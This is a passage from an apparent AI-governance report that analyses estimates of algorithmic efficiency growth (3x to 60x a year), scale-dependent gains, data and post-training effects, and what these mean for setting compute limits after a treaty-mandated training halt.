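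Estimating k requires models that differ in size but not in method. Enough data was available for three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. With this value, the estimated b for frontier models rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year. At fixed compute, capability rose by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the frontier's total gain of 0.55 units.

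The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. If methods add 0.3 units a year, efficiency improves about 4.5x a year when k is 0.20, as in LLaMA 2, and about 12x when k is 0.12, as in LLaMA 3.1. The team also recalculated the rise in b for each family, and estimated 4x a year using LLaMA 2 and 20x using LLaMA 3.1. They distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it. Their full range is 1x to 50x a year.

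The range is much narrower, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, when progress is expressed as capability gained at fixed compute. This is partly because the formula for the compute multiple divides by k and then takes an exponential, so a small error in k becomes a large error in the multiple. Capability gained at fixed compute is also closer to what evaluators will see at the first gate, where developers return to a limit with better methods.

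They tried several other approaches:

| Approach | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Include distilled models | 5x | Not given as a multiple |
| Estimate k from all models with known compute | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Follow the best methods instead of the most capable models | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Regress capability on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Compare models of similar capability directly | 10x | 2x to 400x |

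Estimating k from all models probably gives too low a rate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. Direct comparison can give far too high a rate if the pair of models is unrepresentative. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

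### The claim of sixtyfold

The highest of the main estimates comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which measures catch-up progress among models from 2023 to 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. For each of a series of score levels, Scher picked out the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model had. The slope of a line through those models gave the yearly rate for that level.

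The slope is about 9x a year at the 20-point level, 26x at 35 and 30,000x at 45. Scher's median across levels is 16x. Averaging the logarithms, weighted by how much he trusted each level, gives 57x, which he rounds to 60x. His overall expectation for the following year was 20x, lower than the headline 60x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and beat Qwen2.5-72B, which had taken 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP seven and a half months earlier. That is an 11x reduction, or about 47x a year. The comparison shows that very fast catch-up can happen, but he chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

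The average depends heavily on the method used. An unweighted average of the logarithms gives 30x instead of 57x, and a plain average of the yearly multiples gives about 2,500x. Leaving out the level at 45 points lowers the weighted average from 57x to about 25x. The median of 16x is therefore more robust than the 57x average, although each slope is still based on at most eight models.

### Objections and replies

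One critic replied to Scher that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The critic argued that any later model that matched them would therefore seem to show great progress. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought this was a large change from dropping two models, and preferred the median.

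The critic also argued that a method whose results range from about 1x to tens of thousands could not be reliable. Scher replied that the spread was a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most of the results were still well above the 3x rate he had previously believed. This reasonably supports the claim that catch-up is faster than 3x, but is little help in choosing between 16x and 60x.

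Two further objections concern the scores. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on popular tests, and some test questions may have leaked into their training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so they use more compute when run and seem to need less in training. Scher accepted the first objection. He answered the second by saying that reasoning is a real improvement in method and that running a model usually costs little compared with a dangerous actor's budget. The critic thought this cost would matter more for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

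By the end of the dispute, Scher and the critic were making similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored about 66 on the index after roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenfold reduction, and warned that even this would overstate the underlying progress. Their disagreement over 60x was therefore mostly about how to summarise the past, and both expected catch-up to be several times faster than threefold a year.

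### Why the figures differ

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, models of 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Image recognition | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x (95%) |
| Leading models on a broad capability scale | 6x | 1x to 50x (across model families) |
| Followers matching earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) |
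| Ho's best guess for all training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Part of the gap comes from post-training. The threefold estimate leaves it out, while the newer ones capture some of it because they score finished models. Epoch AI's research list, *AI software progress*, says reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer on some tests. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on tests of science and mathematics. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for post-training, because companies publish too little about the compute they spend on it. The review found only one figure, an informal 3x from Anthropic given without reasoning.

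The answer also depends on whether one looks at followers or leaders. A follower can train on the output of a stronger model and already knows that the goal is reachable. According to Ho's review, distillation lets developers reach an existing capability more cheaply but does not take them past the best model anyone has trained. But Scher notes that if extra compute brings sharply smaller gains at the frontier, leaders may depend on better methods even more than followers do.

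The capability scale allows a rough check on whether the leaders' efficiency could be improving 60x a year. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of frontier progress roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. With k at 0.168, a 60x efficiency gain would account for all 0.69 units, so the extra compute that leaders were also using would have contributed nothing. If their compute grew fourfold a year, as it had over the previous decade, better methods would account for about 15x, which is close to Scher's median. That figure would be about 8x if k were as high as in LLaMA 2, and about 78x if it were as low as in LLaMA 3.1, so 60x is unlikely for leaders but not ruled out.

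Recent benchmarks inflate measured progress because they test skills that nobody trained for in 2023, such as using software tools over many steps. Older models do badly on them for reasons that have little to do with training compute. Ho suspects that tuning to the test also exaggerates progress, but only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to real work.

The estimates also miss many of the strongest models because their training compute is secret, and Scher left out models with weak compute estimates. These omissions can make progress look too fast. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have been the first to reach Grok 3's level, possibly with less compute, in which case the line would have started lower and fallen less steeply. They can also make progress look too slow if a closed laboratory's most efficient model is missing from the data. The critic of the 60x figure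 expected the second effect to be larger.

Some published estimates also measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3x to 60x, with the pre-training figure at one end and Scher's catch-up figure at the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6x for algorithms and then "conservatively" estimates 10x a year for effective compute, which includes better hardware and larger budgets. Ho's 10x is for methods and data alone. If raw compute grows fourfold a year, an overall 10x leaves only 2.5x for methods. A drafter who confused the two 10x figures would misjudge the efficiency gains during an 18-month halt by a factor of eight.

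### Signs of a faster pace in 2026

All these estimates use models released before 2026, and the pace may have risen since. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study, based on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which found that the pace there may have doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research.

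METR saw Anthropic's internal records of algorithmic efficiency, which outside researchers lack. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the redactions cover most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published findings still allow a rough conversion from capability growth to efficiency growth. Suppose that before October 2025 compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, and that capability keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If capability then grows 1.9 times as fast while compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to improve about 105x a year. At 1.5 times, the low end of the interval, it has to improve about 29x.

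These conversions are not METR's, and the exact numbers deserve little weight. They assume that the straight line still holds for models well beyond those Ho and colleagues used to fit it, and that higher benchmark scores reflect equally large gains in real ability. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3 times. Still, the evidence makes it risky for a treaty to use the threefold rate of 2012 to 2023 as its forecast.

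### A fourfold step after 18 months

Suppose the parties halt training above a limit for 18 months and then raise the limit fourfold, counting only raw FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, it improves by r^1.5 during the halt, so the first run at the new limit is an effective step of 4 × r^1.5.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain over 18 months | Effective size of the 4x step | New raw limit for a true 4x step, as a share of the old one |
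|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 2.2x | 9x | 1.8 |
| 3x | 5.2x | 21x | 0.77 |
| 6x | 15x | 59x | 0.27 |
| 10x | 32x | 126x | 0.13 |
| 16x | 64x | 256x | 0.063 |
| 60x | 465x | about 1,860x | 0.009 |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, the step is already more than five times as large as the parties intended. To get a fourfold step in effective compute, they would have to lower the raw limit by about 23%. Efficiency gains alone would reach fourfold after about 15 months of halt, and any increase in the raw limit after that would make the step too large. At 10x a year, the gains would reach fourfold after about seven months, and at 60x after about four.

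The required cuts to the limit become impractical at the faster rates. If the old limit was 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, a true fourfold step with efficiency improving 60x a year would require lowering the limit to 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the size at which the draft requires developers to report a run.

The jump looks less extreme when measured as capability. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, 18 months of better methods add 0.45 units at fixed compute, and the fourfold increase in FLOP adds another 0.23. The total of 0.68 units is about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the parties meant to allow less than a quarter of that gap. With their range for better methods of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, the jump would be between a third and nine tenths of the gap. An evaluator would find any of these jumps worrying, but describing the step as two thirds of the way from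 GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives a better idea of the danger than describing it as 59 times the effective compute.

The table assumes that efficiency kept improving at its old rate during the halt, which is uncertain when nobody can train large models. It also assumes that one developer applies every gain in its first run. Laboratories keep many methods secret, so a developer might have only part of the gain. With half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, its effective step would be 9x if efficiency improved 3x a year, 32x at 16x a year, and 86x at 60x a year. If methods spread more fully, through publication or staff changing jobs, the step would be closer to the figures in the table.

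The rows for 16x and 60x also require that a rate measured on followers applies to the models in question, which depends on where the limit is. If the halt stops training at the frontier, a developer that resumes has no stronger model to copy, and the leaders' rate is the better guide. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP while models trained on more than 10^26 are still in use, developers below the limit are followers, and catch-up rates could apply to the first steps unless the treaty forbids training on the older models' output.

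But copying would stop helping once the new models matched the best old ones. A 1,860x step from 10^24 FLOP would bring effective compute to about 1.9 × 10^27, probably well beyond any existing model. Developers could not get the last part of that step by copying, so 1,860x is more plausible as an upper bound than as a forecast. The 256x step would reach about 2.6 × 10^26, roughly where the largest existing models may already be, so evaluators would at least have seen comparable capabilities before.

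For a halt at the frontier, Ho's best guess of 10x a year is the most reasonable central figure, because it covers all of training and accounts for the weaknesses in the other estimates. But even within his 80% interval of 2x to 50x, the fourfold step could be a jump of 11x to about 1,400x in effective compute. To be safe at the top of that interval, parties would have to cut the raw limit almost ninetyfold before letting anyone resume. They would do better to measure how much methods have improved before choosing the step. They could do this by allowing a few runs far below the old limit and comparing the results with models from before the halt.

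## Whether one number can express all efficiency gains

Estimates of yearly progress usually treat the conversion factor A as a single number. That works only if a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a huge one, and the same share for every skill that researchers might test. Neither condition holds in general. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if the first condition held, the lines for the old and new methods would be parallel on a graph of capability against training compute.

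### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether efficiency gains are the same at every scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find which inventions had produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They expressed each gain as a function, f(C), where an old method using C FLOP does as well as a new one using C / f(C). If f is the same at every C, one number describes the gain. If f rises with C, the method is scale-dependent, and any single number is right for only one size of run.

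The group took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. For example, the newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and the newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) cut it by 1.67. The gains from separate components overlapped. Multiplying the gains of four components predicts 3.55x, but all four together gave only 1.33x, or 2.7x by another way of measuring. An inspector who multiplied separate factors would therefore overstate A and set the raw limit too low, which errs on the side of caution.

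They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes. One was a modern transformer, one a "retro" transformer with the four older components, and one an LSTM, the kind of network that led the field before transformers arrived in 2017. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old. In each family, loss fell along the curve

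loss − 1.9 = K × C^(−a)

where 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and K and a are constants for that family. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so one factor describes the difference between them fairly well. The LSTM fell further behind as runs grew, needing 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times to reach 4.4. At 2017 compute levels, the extrapolated gap is about 77x. MIRI's treaty drafters cite 7.2x as the transformer's gain, which by these estimates is right only for very small runs.

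When two methods have different scaling exponents, raising the compute limit raises A even if nobody invents anything. An LSTM that matches a transformer trained on C FLOP needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Raising a raw FLOP limit on transformers fourfold is therefore a 6.8-fold step in effective compute when the LSTM is the reference method.

The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. A recipe from 2020 put most of any extra compute into parameters. The work behind Chinchilla showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow together. Gundlach's group did not train models for this comparison, but derived a formula for the gain from the two published recipes. It gives these values:

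| Size of a run with the 2020 recipe | Gain from the 2022 recipe |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2x |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4x |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18x |

To compare these changes with the historical total, the group extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a notable 2023 model. At that size, the move from LSTMs to transformers with the 2020 recipe gives a gain of 352x, and the better recipe gives another 3.7x. The scale-independent changes multiply this by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x. Because the gains multiply, the group compares their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

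That 88% comes from a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the sizes that matter. When the group varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Other researchers might also find better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have studied. The two changes still made up most of the total throughout the test, so the claim that scale matters is much better supported than the percentage.

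A smaller study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), supports it. Josephson's team added three methods that help at any size to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured a combined gain of 3.5x. From published work, they estimated the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x in large runs. The study is weaker evidence because the team sorted methods partly by reading the literature and did not test them at several sizes. One of the three methods makes chips run faster without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP was probably below 3.5x.

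*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses figures from an earlier draft of the MIT paper to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had never grown. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400x from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

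Forethought thinks even this may understate the effect of scale, because Gundlach's group treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant gain of 2x. Two other studies found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates differ widely. One put it at 7x for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20x for 10^20 FLOP.

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on run size would hold back progress more than MIRI's drafters assumed, which weakens their case for restricting research. This conclusion holds while the cap stays low. Once the parties start raising the cap, developers would also gain more from any scale-dependent methods they already know with each increase.

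The change of recipe in the table shows how the paired runs that inspectors would use to estimate A could lead them to set the wrong allowance. Suppose the 2020 recipe is the reference method, the limit is 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, and a developer wants to use the 2022 recipe. Paired runs at 10^22 FLOP give a factor of 3.4, so the inspectors allow 2.9 × 10^23 raw FLOP. At full size the factor is 18, so they should have allowed about 5.7 × 10^22. The finished model matches a run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the 2020 recipe, seventeen times the limit. More careful inspectors would notice that the factor had nearly doubled between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. If they assumed that it would keep growing at that rate, they would estimate a factor of 11, and the allowance would still be about 50% too large.

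The size of the mistake also depends on the reference method. The developer used about five times as much compute as it should have, but the old recipe needs seventeen times as much to catch up, because it wastes more compute as runs grow. In a starker example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts models with no change in method, and efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but not at all against an ordinary transformer. A treaty should therefore compare each new method with the one used for the last approved model, even though errors accumulate over a chain of comparisons.

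Small runs can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." This error reduces the developer's allowance but doesn't harm safety.

### Better data

Gundlach's group ran no experiments on data, partly because loss is a poor way to compare datasets. A model trained mostly on textbooks will predict textbooks well and chat messages badly, so its loss depends on the text used to test it.

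Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, though he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. He attributes almost all of the difference to data that developers chose or generated for the tasks they wanted the model to do. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and suggests getting it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

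In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data was worth 12 times the compute and the newest recipe 3.7 times. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because the improvements in test score roughly add up. But the gains overlap a good deal when measured in compute. Together they came to 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, whereas independent gains would multiply to about 44x (12 × 3.7).

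The advantage of better data may shrink in large runs. Patel and Han suspect that small models gain most from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste, whereas large models can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering data helps at low compute and hurts at high compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studied two ways to stretch a fixed stock of text, repeating it and paraphrasing it, in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. The value of the extra text depended on the size of the model and the amount of text per parameter, and it levelled off as the amount of derived text grew. So a factor for data may fall with size while a factor for architecture rises.

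The gain from training on a stronger model's text is even harder to express in FLOP. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters. Its developers used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train it, roughly 2.5% of that on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca performed about as well as ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken ten times as much compute.

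A treaty could count Orca as 8 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used in its own training, as 8 × 10^23, the compute of the model it matched, or as about 2 × 10^25, a common estimate for GPT-4, the stronger of its teachers. The lowest figure leaves out the teacher's compute. The highest counts a run that OpenAI would have made anyway toward a small model's total, and would count it again for the next student. The middle figure corresponds to a conversion factor of ten, but only for developers that can learn from a stronger model. The leader has none, so its factor is perhaps one.

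Data that companies buy from human experts takes almost no FLOP to produce. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. If a lab bought such data during a halt, its next training run would produce a better model with the same FLOP.

### What a model can gain after the count

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They estimated it for techniques that improve an existing model, such as teaching it to use a calculator or showing it worked examples.

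One example is a method of checking each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the answer, which raised a model's score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the method is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the techniques they studied improved performance on some test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. If an extra 1% gives the same improvement as a fivefold increase, each FLOP of fine-tuning improves the model as much as 400 FLOP of additional ordinary training. A raw count that includes fine-tuning, as the European Commission's does, still gives both kinds of FLOP equal weight.

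The survey predates reasoning models. In 2023, asking a model to work step by step improved its results on many tests as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would have, but made it about ten times as expensive to run. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's low training compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. It also finds that the faster growth in capabilities after April 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

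Nobody has published a curve that converts reinforcement learning compute into pre-training compute. Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning probably grows with scale, because a model must already solve some problems before there is any success to reward, and because small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. It acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. Much of the value of reinforcement learning may lie in how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

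A model can also improve with no further training. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, wrote many candidate solutions to each problem and then chose a few to submit. In Davidson and colleagues' analysis, a version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand, even though the larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute. A user who generates a thousand times as many candidates can therefore multiply A by about 100 after inspectors have counted the training compute.

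Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found no obligations tied to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs, in the EU's threshold, the revoked American one or the British code of practice. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because developers can trade it against training. But a treaty limit on a training run must be set before anyone knows how much users will spend on running the model. The parties could instead fix a running budget for the tests and state A for that budget. The budget should be generous, because running a model for one user costs very little compared with training it, and one user may be enough to do serious damage.

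### A different factor for every test

Minerva shows how much the choice of test matters. Google made it by fine-tuning its language model PaLM on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific papers, using about 10% of PaLM's training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain on four tests, first from fine-tuning alone and then with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer.

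| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700x | 1,200,000x |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67x | 2,400x |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 5x | 6x |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science) | 5x | 12x |

Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high and attribute them to the straight-line assumption. Comparing two models directly avoids that assumption. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on both of the harder tests, though PaLM had used about 67 times as much compute. That supports a gain of more than 67x on MATH, still over thirteen times the gain on school mathematics.

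A huge factor may reflect the test more than the technique, because the factor grows very large when extra compute does little for the skill being tested. Suppose a technique adds 15 points to a test score. If ordinary training adds 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the technique is equivalent to 10x the compute. If ordinary training adds only 5 points, the same technique is equivalent to 1,000x.

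Efficiency gains also differ between tasks across whole generations of models, though less sharply. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, the advantages of particular companies, and a remainder specific to each model. Shared progress was worth 7.5x on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 11x on hard mathematics problems.

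The differences that remained after allowing for date, developer and compute were much larger. A model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient on MMLU-Pro as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on the mathematics. Some of this is noise and some is specialisation, since a developer may tune one model for mathematics and another for conversation. Because of this spread, an inspector can't assign an efficiency factor to a company and apply it to its next run.

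Methods explained much less of the performance of frontier models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the leading models of the first and last periods they compared. This supports counting raw FLOP when training runs grow that much. Steps out of a halt would be closer to fourfold, so differences of 7.5x or 41x would be larger than the step itself.

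Some improvements have no finite efficiency factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several that do not fit the idea of efficiency, including image handling and tool use. A model that accepts only text cannot describe a photograph, however much text it is trained on. Gundlach and colleagues also note that their function may be undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's level.

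### Why a rough factor may still beat a factor of one

A treaty that counts raw FLOP also uses a conversion factor, with A set to 1 for every method, size of run and skill. That value is almost always too low, because developers seldom adopt a method that gets less out of their compute. Even at the low end of the 80% interval in Epoch AI's review, efficiency doubles each year.

Even a badly wrong estimate of the efficiency gain can be closer to the truth than counting raw FLOP, which amounts to using a factor of 1. If the true factor is 10, the raw count is too low by a factor of ten, while estimates of 3 and 30 are each off by a factor of about three. In general, any estimate between 1 and the square of the true factor is closer to it, as a ratio, than 1 is.

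Underestimating the factor is the more serious error, because it lets developers train a stronger model than the parties meant to allow. Overestimating it leads to a weaker model, and the parties can correct the limit at the next gate. The parties could therefore ask for a range instead of a single estimate and divide the limit by its upper end. A developer whose factor lies between 5 and 15 would get a fifteenth of the effective limit in raw FLOP. If the true factor is 5, its run would be a third of the size the parties intended.

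Such a rule would give the developer a reason to pay for better measurements, since a narrower range would mean a larger allowance. If the rule used the middle of the range instead, the developer would gain by keeping the estimate vague and arguing for the low end.

Using the highest estimate from any test would make the limit absurdly low. Minerva's 1,700x would cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 6 × 10^20, less than a tenth of the size at which MIRI's draft begins to require reports. The parties would have to choose which skills count, and should discard estimates that depend on extrapolating far beyond any real model. If a technique helps with only one dangerous skill, a limit on that specific capability is better than a factor that lowers the allowed size of every run.

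There is also no credible upper estimate yet of the gains from post-training or from computation at the time of use. A separate cap on post-training FLOP, combined with tests that allow a large compute budget at the time of use, would probably handle these gains better than a conversion factor. Davidson and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would add a buffer for techniques that people discover later.

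Dividing by an upper bound on efficiency gains resembles the safety margin that supporters of raw FLOP propose. But one margin for the whole field has to cover the most efficient developer, and the spread that Mertens and colleagues found suggests it would be very large for everyone else. A range for each method can be narrower if inspectors can see the method.

The margin inspectors need to add to their estimate depends mainly on the size of the paired runs. In the example of the two recipes, inspectors who had tested up to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated would have needed to multiply their estimate by more than 1.5 to cover the true factor at 10^24. If they had also run a pair at 10^23, adding about 13% would have been enough. That pair would have used about a fifth of the FLOP of a full-size run.

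## Whether efficiency keeps improving during a halt

The first escalation step has to allow for the efficiency gains that accumulated during the halt. The earlier example of an 18-month halt assumed that methods kept improving at their old rate. If research stopped along with training, a fourfold step in raw FLOP would be close to fourfold in effective compute too. The size of the gains depends on the inputs to research, which are computing power for experiments, skilled people, money and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the work. A halt on large training runs may prevent only the largest experiments and leave these inputs otherwise intact.

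### How much computing power a new method takes

In July 2025, Peter Barnett of MIRI measured what such experiments had cost in the past. For *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, he listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. He went back to the paper that introduced each one, added up the FLOP of the experiments it reported, and noted the speed of the hardware. Four examples show the range, with speeds converted here into H100s:

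| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW (a rule for adjusting parameters) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to do one step of the transformer) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (a way to split a model's memory among chips) | Negligible | 50 |

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various compute caps. About half would have fit under a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training run, roughly 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have fit under a hardware cap of eight H100s, which at full speed perform 10^21 operations in about 35 hours. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

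Both caps are stricter than the MIRI draft's lower limits of 16 H100s and 10^22 FLOP. Scher points out that eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

Half of the innovations need not account for half of the efficiency gain. Developing the transformer, probably the most valuable innovation in the catalogue, took only 4% of the FLOP that the cap allows. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, many because they produce the same mathematical result faster or with less memory. These innovations save time and money but leave the conversion factor unchanged.

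Barnett may also have underestimated how much compute the innovations required. Papers rarely report failed experiments, later teams often confirmed that an idea works in larger models, and closed companies do not disclose their methods. He covered only pre-training, so his study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, where many recent gains have come from.

The compute used to develop each innovation has also been rising. Excluding the nine innovations that used the least, it grew about 2.5x a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1x, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3x. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, so a halt that began in 2028 could hold research back more than his headline result suggests.

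But researchers may use more compute mainly because they have more. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Scarcity seems less likely to make them more inventive overall. An analysis of Chinese AI in the newsletter ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho's argument that there is little reason to expect laboratories with little compute to find better methods faster than those with plenty. Chinese companies have produced important efficiency gains with about a sixteenth of the compute of the leading American laboratories, but they have also borrowed many methods that the Americans had already proved, and there would be fewer of these to borrow in a halt.

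### Ideas that only a large run can test

Researchers under a cap could keep proposing methods, but they could not learn which ones work at full size. Scher cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who have found that many promising ideas scale poorly.

The problem is worse for scale-dependent methods, whose advantage may be too slight to notice in a small experiment. The transformer's advantage was already large in small runs, but a scale-dependent method with a smaller advantage might look no better at 10^20 FLOP than the method it would replace, and researchers would have no reason to pursue it.

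This slows discovery but also makes the accumulated gains harder to predict. Suppose laboratories come out of a halt with ten promising methods, each of which made training small models 30% more efficient. If all ten worked at full size and their gains multiplied, training would be about 14 times as efficient. If only three worked, it would be 2.2 times as efficient. Until somebody trained a large model, neither the laboratories nor the inspectors who had to set its limit would know which case they were in.

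How heavily research depends on compute is still unsettled. Scher notes that there is no public answer for frontier laboratories and that studies of automated AI research disagree. The effect of a halt on efficiency also depends on its design. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP leaves plenty of compute for experiments. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, however, describes a stopgap in which companies could have to use all their compute to run models for customers, leaving none for experiments. Companies that followed that rule for 18 months would have only theory, published results and whatever they could test on hardware outside the rule.

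### AI systems as researchers

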